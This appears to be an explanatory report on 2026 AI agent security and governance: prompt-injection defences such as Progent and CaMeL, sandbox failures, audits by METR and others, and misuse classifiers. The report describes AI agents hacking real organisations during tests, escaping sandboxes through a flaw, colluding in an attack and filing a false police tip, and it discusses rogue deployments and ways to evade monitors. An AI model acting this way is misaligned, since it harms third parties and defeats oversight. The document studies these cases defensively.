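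AC4A can also hide parts of a web page from an agent that works through a browser. Sharma and Grossman believe it is the first system to control browser access this precisely. They demonstrate it with a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involves a calendar, a travel website and a payment wallet. These case studies show that real applications can use such permissions, but unlike the Progent tests, they don't measure how many attacks the permissions would stop or how many ordinary tasks they would disrupt.

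Sharma and Grossman call access control "necessary but insufficient". AC4A enforces the permissions it is given, but it cannot check whether they are sensible. It also relies on the application to label its contents correctly. An agent allowed to see only this week's calendar can still learn about next week if an event is marked "weekly".

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps text from strangers away from the model that makes the decisions. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a program for carrying it out. A second model extracts information from the emails but has no access to tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every tool call. For example, if an address came from a stranger's email, the software can refuse to send private data there.

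*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Both papers describe CaMeL as considerably safer than methods that rely on carefully worded instructions to the model.

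In Alice's job, the loss comes from CaMeL's rule that text from an email cannot add steps to the plan. This rule defeats the stranger's instruction, but it also stops the agent from acting on her to-do list, which is in an email too. She would have to tell the agent herself to summarise her messages and post the result on Slack, which is the work she was trying to avoid. Progent would let the list add steps if somebody approved the wider permissions, so it depends more on that person's judgement.

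### When people approve everything

Asking a person to approve each risky action becomes a weaker safeguard the more often it happens. Suppose an agent asks Alice to approve 200 actions a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. She will see a harmful request about once every 50 working days, and by then she is probably clicking "yes" without reading.

AWS calls this "consent fatigue" and advises companies not to send every change to a person. Its guide reserves human approval for changes that are irreversible, sensitive or hard to judge, and lets automated checks handle many low-risk ones. It also warns that teams will find ways around checks that slow them down too much. AWS sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in keeping approvals quick, but a person who is sent every change ends up approving them all while believing they are supervising.

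In Progent's main tests, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every request for wider permissions, to simulate a user who never refuses, and attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.0% of the time. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every later request to widen them, no attack succeeded. Progent can also refuse all such requests automatically. This was the safest of the fully automatic settings, but it would stop a job like Alice's at the to-do list.

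The small difference between 1.0% and zero is reassuring, but the careless user loses Progent's main guarantee. If every request for wider permissions succeeds, the logic program no longer blocks anything. The agent is then safe only as long as the hostile email doesn't fool the model writing the rules. That model did well against the attacks in the benchmark but might do worse against messages designed to deceive it.

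Better limits can also reduce the number of approval requests. Only 6% of Progent's proposed rule changes widened the agent's permissions and so needed approval. If the system proposed a change after each of Alice's 200 actions, she would get about 12 requests a day instead of 200. Those 12 would also be the most worth reading, because a hostile email can't get the agent to do anything its current permissions forbid unless they are widened. The benchmark's tasks are fairly short, though, and the share might be higher or lower for longer jobs.

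A sandbox also reduces the number of permission requests, because an agent that can only damage its own temporary copy of the files doesn't need approval for each edit. It needs approval only for actions that affect something outside the sandbox. Anthropic uses sandboxes or automatic classifiers for the most autonomous agents its staff run. A classifier replaces the person's decision with a model's, which doesn't get tired but makes mistakes of its own.

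### The open door in Anthropic's tests

In Anthropic's four incidents, nobody had put the limits on Claude's access in place. All four happened in hacking exercises built by an outside partner, the security company Irregular. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding between the two companies.

A person familiar with the matter gave a slightly different account in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. The source said that the exercises had internet access to make them realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on how to run such tests. So each side may have thought the arrangement was safe. In a very similar incident with the same partner, OpenAI's models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

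Several safeguards that would normally have limited the damage were missing. The usual protections against hacking were off for the tests, there was no live monitoring, and none of Claude's instructions listed the systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic admitted in August that it "had been largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. That configuration was wrong, and no other safeguard kept Claude from reaching other people's computers.

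The false statement that there was no internet access may have made things worse, because a model that believes it has reason to conclude that anything it can reach is part of the exercise, including a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was a legitimate target because it could reach the website from the exercise and the name matched. Anthropic found that the model went ahead much less often when researchers reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

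In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI had closed its sandbox, but its models got out through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic looked for similar cases in its own recent tests and found none of a model breaking through its sandbox's boundary. It did find that models had exploited various misconfigurations, though none of these had led to a break-in elsewhere. So at Anthropic, mistakes in setting up sandboxes seem to have been more common than flaws in the sandboxes themselves. That could change as models get better at finding flaws.

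These mistakes are easier to fix, because a company can check a setting before it starts the test. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But it also considers the models' behaviour a problem in its own right, since a model should behave well even when a limit fails.

### Closing the environments

Anthropic now requires its partners to follow a set of practices when they test unreleased models with reduced protections against hacking:

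- The test runs in a sandbox with no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.
- The partner verifies these settings before every test.
- Before the real test, the model examines the sandbox for weaknesses and tries to escape, with people supervising closely and the internet disconnected.
- The partner confirms that the task can be solved.
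- Every set of instructions names the permitted targets and actions.

Requiring that test tasks be solvable gives agents less reason to try to escape the sandbox. Agents given an impossible task often look for a solution somewhere they shouldn't, as many did in the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic also asks partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts about the environment. If the settings are wrong, an instruction still applies, but a factual claim becomes false and may mislead the model about everything it sees.

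Clear instructions alone are not enough to keep an agent within its limits. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated limits. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a real one. A company could hardly rely on that, whereas a disconnected network keeps an agent from reaching outside systems however it behaves.

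Anthropic had started some of its other changes in April, before it discovered any of the incidents. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless somebody had specifically allowed it, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. In that work, Anthropic mostly overlooked tests, especially those its partners ran. It has since moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes, and on 9 October it cut live internet access from all its internal tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*.

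OpenAI rebuilt its research environment in stages. In August it described stronger sandboxes for any code written by a model, and for software that might be compromised while handling a model's output. It designed its network so that an intruder who took over one service would have to get past another barrier to reach the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

Despite these measures, a badly configured server let a research model get online during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI then moved all training of its most advanced models offline. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so their environment needs stricter limits than a finished product's.

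The models now search and read a stored copy of the web. A model can learn from a stored page, but it can't log in to a real account, publish a package or submit a form that reaches anybody. Several of the 2026 incidents could not have happened there. For example, if Claude Haiku 4.5 had filled in a stored copy of the Philadelphia police's tip form, the police would have received nothing.

The isolation is incomplete because OpenAI still needs some outside connections to run and monitor the tests. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new environment, and they found weaknesses that it had to fix. Constantin reported that the models found no easy way to escape undetected by its monitors, but OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about yet. It plans to keep training offline until it has better safeguards.

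### Limits that get in the way of the job

Access limits have one advantage over monitoring and alignment because they don't depend on knowing what the agent intends. Sharma and Grossman treat the agent as untrusted from the start. An agent asked to find room for a meeting might delete an existing event because it misunderstood, because it followed instructions in a hostile email, or because its developer built it to cause trouble. If it has permission only to read the calendar, it can't delete the event in any of these cases.

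The limit also lets a company work out the most it could lose. If an agent can issue no more than ten refunds a day, each of up to £50, its refunds can cost the company at most £500 a day, however clever the agent is, provided the software enforcing the limit works. A monitor that catches 99% of bad refunds doesn't cap the loss, because the one it misses could be for any amount.

But limiting an agent's permissions can't stop it from misusing the ones it has. The hostile email could contain an instruction to leave an urgent warning out of Alice's summary. The agent would make only permitted tool calls, to read her emails and message her on Slack, so Progent would not block them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent does not address attacks that change only what an agent writes. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the police was a harm of this kind.

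Safety tests create a similar conflict. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave two models internet access for its hacking tests and did not tell them to avoid using it. The models took 19 actions to try to compromise real people and organisations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, Axios reported. The institute is now building controls on when its agents can go online. Testing the models offline would have protected those people and organisations, but it would have shown less about how the models behave on the internet, where customers will use them.

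The conflict between limiting an agent's access and keeping it useful is hardest to avoid in finished products. A travel agent that can only read a stored copy of the web can't book a flight. To be useful, it needs the traveller's calendar, a live connection to a booking site and a way to pay. The traveller can hide unrelated appointments, choose the site and cap the price, but the agent can still buy the wrong ticket within those limits.

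## Do audits by outsiders make AI companies safer?

Field experiments in India and Indonesia have shown that outside audits can change how organisations behave. In both, the auditors did not depend on the people they checked, and somebody had the power to punish bad results. Audits of AI companies usually lack at least one of these conditions. They have found flaws in the companies' safeguards, and the companies have fixed some of them, but nobody has measured whether the audits prevented any harm.

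### What an auditor can examine

Outside auditors can test a model by giving it tasks, or read transcripts of what it did. They can also attack a company's monitors and sandboxes to see whether they can be bypassed, or examine why managers made certain decisions, such as judging a model safe enough for staff to use. Anyone with an account can test a released model, but only people given access by the company can read its internal transcripts or question its engineers.

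Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that they need earlier and broader access. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using an unreleased model itself, and many depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the deeper evaluations itself.

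On 26 June 2026, the nonprofit METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Updates*, a list of its work. Less than two weeks later, agents running on Sol and on an unreleased model began the collaboration that led to the Hugging Face attack. Even an excellent evaluation of Sol would not have covered the unreleased model or the flaw in OpenAI's systems that let the agents communicate.

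An audit is of little use without access, independence and the right to publish, and a company can weaken any of these without lying. Suppose an evaluator has access and finds that the company's monitor misses a quarter of the attacks she tries. If she needs the company's goodwill to get back in next year, she may understate the problem. If the company can veto her report, it can keep the finding from its customers and regulators.

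### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Because the plants chose and paid the auditors, an auditor who reported too many violations risked losing clients. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested a different arrangement with 473 plants.

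For about half of the plants, picked at random, they changed four things:

- A random draw decided which auditor visited which plant.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- A second team repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the solid particles in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Changing only how the auditors worked then led plants to cut their pollution by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much plants differ from one another. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make a plant in the middle of the group cleaner than about 58%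 of it.

The researchers made all the changes at roughly the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. This matters because some of the changes carry over to AI better than others. METR does not take payment for its independent assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But companies still choose their evaluators, and evaluators need the companies' cooperation. A second team does not normally repeat an AI evaluator's work, and often could not, because it would need the same access.

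The bigger difference is that Gujarat's auditors measured chimney emissions against a legal limit, and the regulator could close a plant that exceeded it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the Hugging Face attack, warns that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that somebody could check. There is also no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to game the test. Choosing auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would not solve this problem.

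### Road audits in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken tested whether the prospect of an audit deters people from stealing. He studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects, but some villages learned before construction began that auditors would definitely check theirs.

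Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared the total with the official accounts to find out how much money was missing. In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, about 28% of the spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced this by about eight percentage points. Encouraging more villagers to help monitor the projects had little effect on average.

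Making an audit 25 times as likely therefore reduced the missing money by less than a third. Some of the misconduct also changed form, as officials in the audited villages gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives.

AI companies might respond in similar ways. Anthropic found the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 while its staff were gathering material for METR, so METR's investigation had an effect before it reached any conclusion. A company that expects auditors to count the runs it monitors will probably monitor more of them, but it may also pay less attention to whatever the auditors don't count. Olken could measure the remaining theft by digging up the roads, but an auditor trying to find out what an AI company failed to record may have nothing to examine.

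### New York's compulsory AI audits

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The central calculation in these audits is simple:

**impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group**

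Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 200 men (30%) and 45 of 200 women (22.5%) for interviews. The impact ratio for women is 22.5% divided by 30%, or 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. The employer could still be liable for discrimination under other laws.

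Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates in the law's first months. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for these required documents from 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

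Enforcement was also weak. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the responsible city department received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Rejected candidates rarely know that software screened them, so few have grounds to complain. The department had checked 32 companies and found one violation, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

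The fine for a first violation is at most $500. If the city catches one violation in 17, the expected fine is about $29, far less than an audit is likely to cost. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so fines can build up, but only once somebody notices.

Local Law 144 deals with bias in simple tools, so its results are weak evidence of what an audit of an advanced model would find. But a law on advanced models could easily have the same weakness in its scope. If it required audits of "dangerous" models and let each company decide which of its models were dangerous, an outsider could not tell whether a company with no audits had no dangerous models or had just not declared them.

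### METR's report on four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in a joint assessment of the AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored its agents.

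METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It examined whether they had the means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make one very hard to shut down. It expected that to change considerably within months. METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

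The companies could not veto the report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But they could redact or anonymise their private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw until it approved its information for publication, and METR would not have announced the withdrawal.

Letting companies leave an assessment silently could make the industry look safer than it is. If six companies joined and the two with the worst results dropped out, readers would see a report on the best four and have no reason to suspect that any were missing. The rules of METR's pilot allowed this, though there is no sign that it happened.

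METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These admissions make METR more believable, but the problem is a milder form of the one in Gujarat, where auditors had reason to please the plants' owners.

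### Six days at OpenAI

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and accepted no payment. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts and made staff available to answer questions, as Wijk and colleagues describe.

The investigators studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, rather than OpenAI's. Their scope excluded related incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's internal investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators reported that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

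The public therefore got an independent account of why the agents attacked, but no independent assessment of whether anyone at OpenAI missed a warning or whether the repairs would work. OpenAI published its own report on the incident, but the investigators did not check it or see it before publication.

METR had asked for much more in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted independent investigators to be able to:

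- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
- read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident in its original environment;
- interview staff;
- search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour.

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour went away. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

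The investigators at OpenAI got some of this, but they could not run the main model. This was a serious gap, because outsiders who can only read what happened cannot test whether a model behaved well by luck. Anthropic tested this by rerunning a model that had abandoned an attack, and learned that it had probably stopped by luck.

METR published two more documents on 14 October, one describing its approach to risk assessment and the other proposing a way to assess the controls that companies place on their agents. In the first, METR reserves the right to tell readers when a company has used its right to redact, and whether any finding depends heavily on the redacted material. The second covers monitors, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another assessment of its controls.

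### Working inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gradually given METR more access, though not with every project. For a review in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. But *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed this review but did not, and it redacted nothing.

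Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Six METR staff get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

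METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic cannot block them. The company can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company made this arrangement because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

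On 5 November, METR published two results that made it clearer how well outside audits work. For one of them, METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

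Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these estimates, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since publishing Anthropic's methods could speed up the race that worries METR.

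For this assessment, Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information, while the October announcement suggests that redactions would be limited to narrow categories. The work began in August, two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. METR's next assessment will be a better test of the new terms.

The other result was a disagreement over a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this, which is some evidence that the evaluators can contradict the company they evaluate.

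### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements fall short of his promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

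The terms differ a good deal from one assessor to the next:

| Audit | People and time | What they examine | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | One-month window | Internal models, and how companies use and monitor agents | Private information; a company could also leave silently |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Three people, six days | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
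| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Models, safety practices and risk management | Material in narrow, agreed categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Confidential information; unconfirmed statements by staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
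| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | The largest reinforcement learning run, then the monitors | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers placed with OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's six staff will look for signs that a model is working against its developers, in training, in tests and in everyday use inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions it worked under. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

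A stricter rule covers what OpenAI's employees tell Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week in October, but the logs didn't show the gap and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that the company refused to confirm something, but not what it was. Yet auditors most need to talk to staff about problems that leave no written record.

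The restriction on Transluce could matter even more. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about that model. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal model. If Transluce had found that model's faults in June under these terms, the public would not have heard about them. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

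METR's assignment may be the most revealing of the four. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI will let it sample versions of the model from different points in training and read the monitoring records.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing, because its specialists will analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may find serious problems, but its reports will not be as credible as an independent audit.

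### What the audits have changed

The clearest improvements have come from asking outsiders to attack a safeguard. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitors. METR (2026) reported that the exercise revealed several new weaknesses and that Anthropic had since fixed some of them. The exercise also produced sample attacks that Anthropic can use to test later versions of the monitors.

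This improved some of Anthropic's monitoring. It didn't help with the hacking tests in which Claude broke into real organisations, because those had no live monitoring. An audit improves the systems the auditors examine, and companies largely choose those systems.

The effect of the similar exercise at OpenAI is harder to judge because the company was already rebuilding its monitors and would have made some of the repairs without the testers.

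The Frontier Risk Report had less visible effect. OpenAI took part in it and so could read METR's warning in May, but two months later it still wasn't monitoring every run in which a model used tools. METR may have influenced other decisions, and companies have little reason to announce that an outsider changed their minds. METR tentatively plans another assessment for late 2026, which could show whether the four companies dealt with the problems described in the report.

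The six-day investigation contributed to OpenAI's report on the attack. There is little reason to credit it for the repairs, because they were outside the investigators' scope and OpenAI had published its new monitoring rules before the investigators reported. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research gave outsiders an estimate of how fast the company was progressing, but METR has no power to make Anthropic act on it. Apollo and Transluce have not yet reported on their work inside OpenAI.

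There are too few AI companies to divide into two groups and repeat the Gujarat experiment, but an experiment inside one company might work. Each quarter, auditors could choose half of its monitored systems at random, test them, and report what they found. Some months later, they could plant the same number of simulated attacks in every system and compare how many each half caught. This would measure whether audits improve safeguards, though not whether better safeguards prevent disasters.

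### Companies that choose their own auditors

In every frontier audit described here, the company decided whom to let in. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. He suggests that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

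Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where supervisors have permanent desks inside the largest banks. Gyges rejects the comparison, and he is right as far as authority is concerned. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor after an embarrassing report, and the supervisor can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees from Anthropic. Operational independence is harder for evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices, on its laptops, and with access that the company can withdraw.

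Other critics doubt METR's independence because they suspect evaluators of being too eager to find danger, rather than too close to the companies, as Gyges suspects. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted work on the dangers of AI. Both worries would ease if other people could repeat the tests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

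*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access that same month, and another evaluator, METR, published its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, a system that lets a company choose some evaluators and turn others away has the weakness that the Gujarat experiment was designed to remove.

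The evaluators reply that limited access now is better than none, and will lead to more. METR called its four-company pilot an excellent step towards an assessment that others could repeat, and Transluce intends to follow its six weeks with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI's terms but still welcomes the programme because the company started it voluntarily. The record partly supports the evaluators. In about a year, METR's access to Anthropic has grown from documents and interviews to desks and internal tools, and METR has used that access to publish a disagreement. At OpenAI, though, the first agreements were weaker than the earlier promise.

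Companies also have a fair reason to be careful about whom they admit, because an evaluator with deep access to several AI companies is an obvious target for anyone who wants their secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

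A public body could screen evaluators for security and expertise, assign them to companies by lot, and pay them from a levy on the companies. At first there may be too few qualified people for a real lottery, and most of them already know someone at the companies. Even so, a company that refused an auditor would have to do so publicly.

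## What do limits on users achieve, and what do users lose?

Limits on users can make misuse slower, more expensive and easier to trace, but only for models that a company runs on its own computers. They also affect everyone else who uses those models. To stop a small number of attackers, AI companies turn down harmless requests from security engineers and biologists, ask people for identity documents and keep records of private conversations.

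### From chosen partners to verified users

A company that thinks a new model is too dangerous for general release can first give it to organisations it trusts. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company wanted defenders to fix them before attackers had a similar model.

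OpenAI gave more people access. That month it added tiers to its own programme, offering more powerful tools to users who passed stronger verification, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. Anthropic later took a similar approach, releasing one model under two names in June. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers to block dangerous requests, while vetted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

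Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access that security professionals have been able to apply for since October. OpenAI has two levels, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity check; decision in about two days |
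| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests | Organisations | 75 users; decision in two weeks or more |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 users; review involves the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, reviewing code | Individuals and organisations | Usually no relaxed safeguards on the newest models |
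| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security tests | Organisations | Separate approval for the specialist model GPT-6 Cyber |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a selfie. A small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Organisations in the upper two tiers must also confirm that they run background checks.

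An identity check shows who opened an account, but not who is using it now or what they intend. A verified account is also worth stealing. Since September OpenAI has required approved individuals to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic prohibits some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, in every tier. Its security tiers leave its biology safeguards in place, and life scientists must apply to a separate programme.

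### What the classifiers block

A misuse classifier is a small AI system that checks users' requests and the main model's answers during use. When one of Fable's classifiers flags a request, a less capable model answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that in Fable 5.2, the current version, Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests and Claude Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests.

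Much of this work is dual-use, which means that the same request could help an attacker or a defender. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, which Fable's classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as break-in testing, which they should block because the company can't tell whether the user has permission.
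- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning public systems, much of which they block as a precaution.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging, which they should allow but sometimes block by mistake.

Anthropic calls the harmless requests it knowingly blocks a "safety margin". Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score, and the company blocks everything above 70. On a typical day, this blocks 90 of 100 harmful requests and 100 of 100,000 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 40 might block nine more harmful requests, but also 1,900 more harmless ones.

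Anthropic set a wide margin for Fable 5 so that it could release the model sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative in biology was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the classifiers improved. In effect, biologists bore the burden of everyone else's earlier access.

### How often attacks get through

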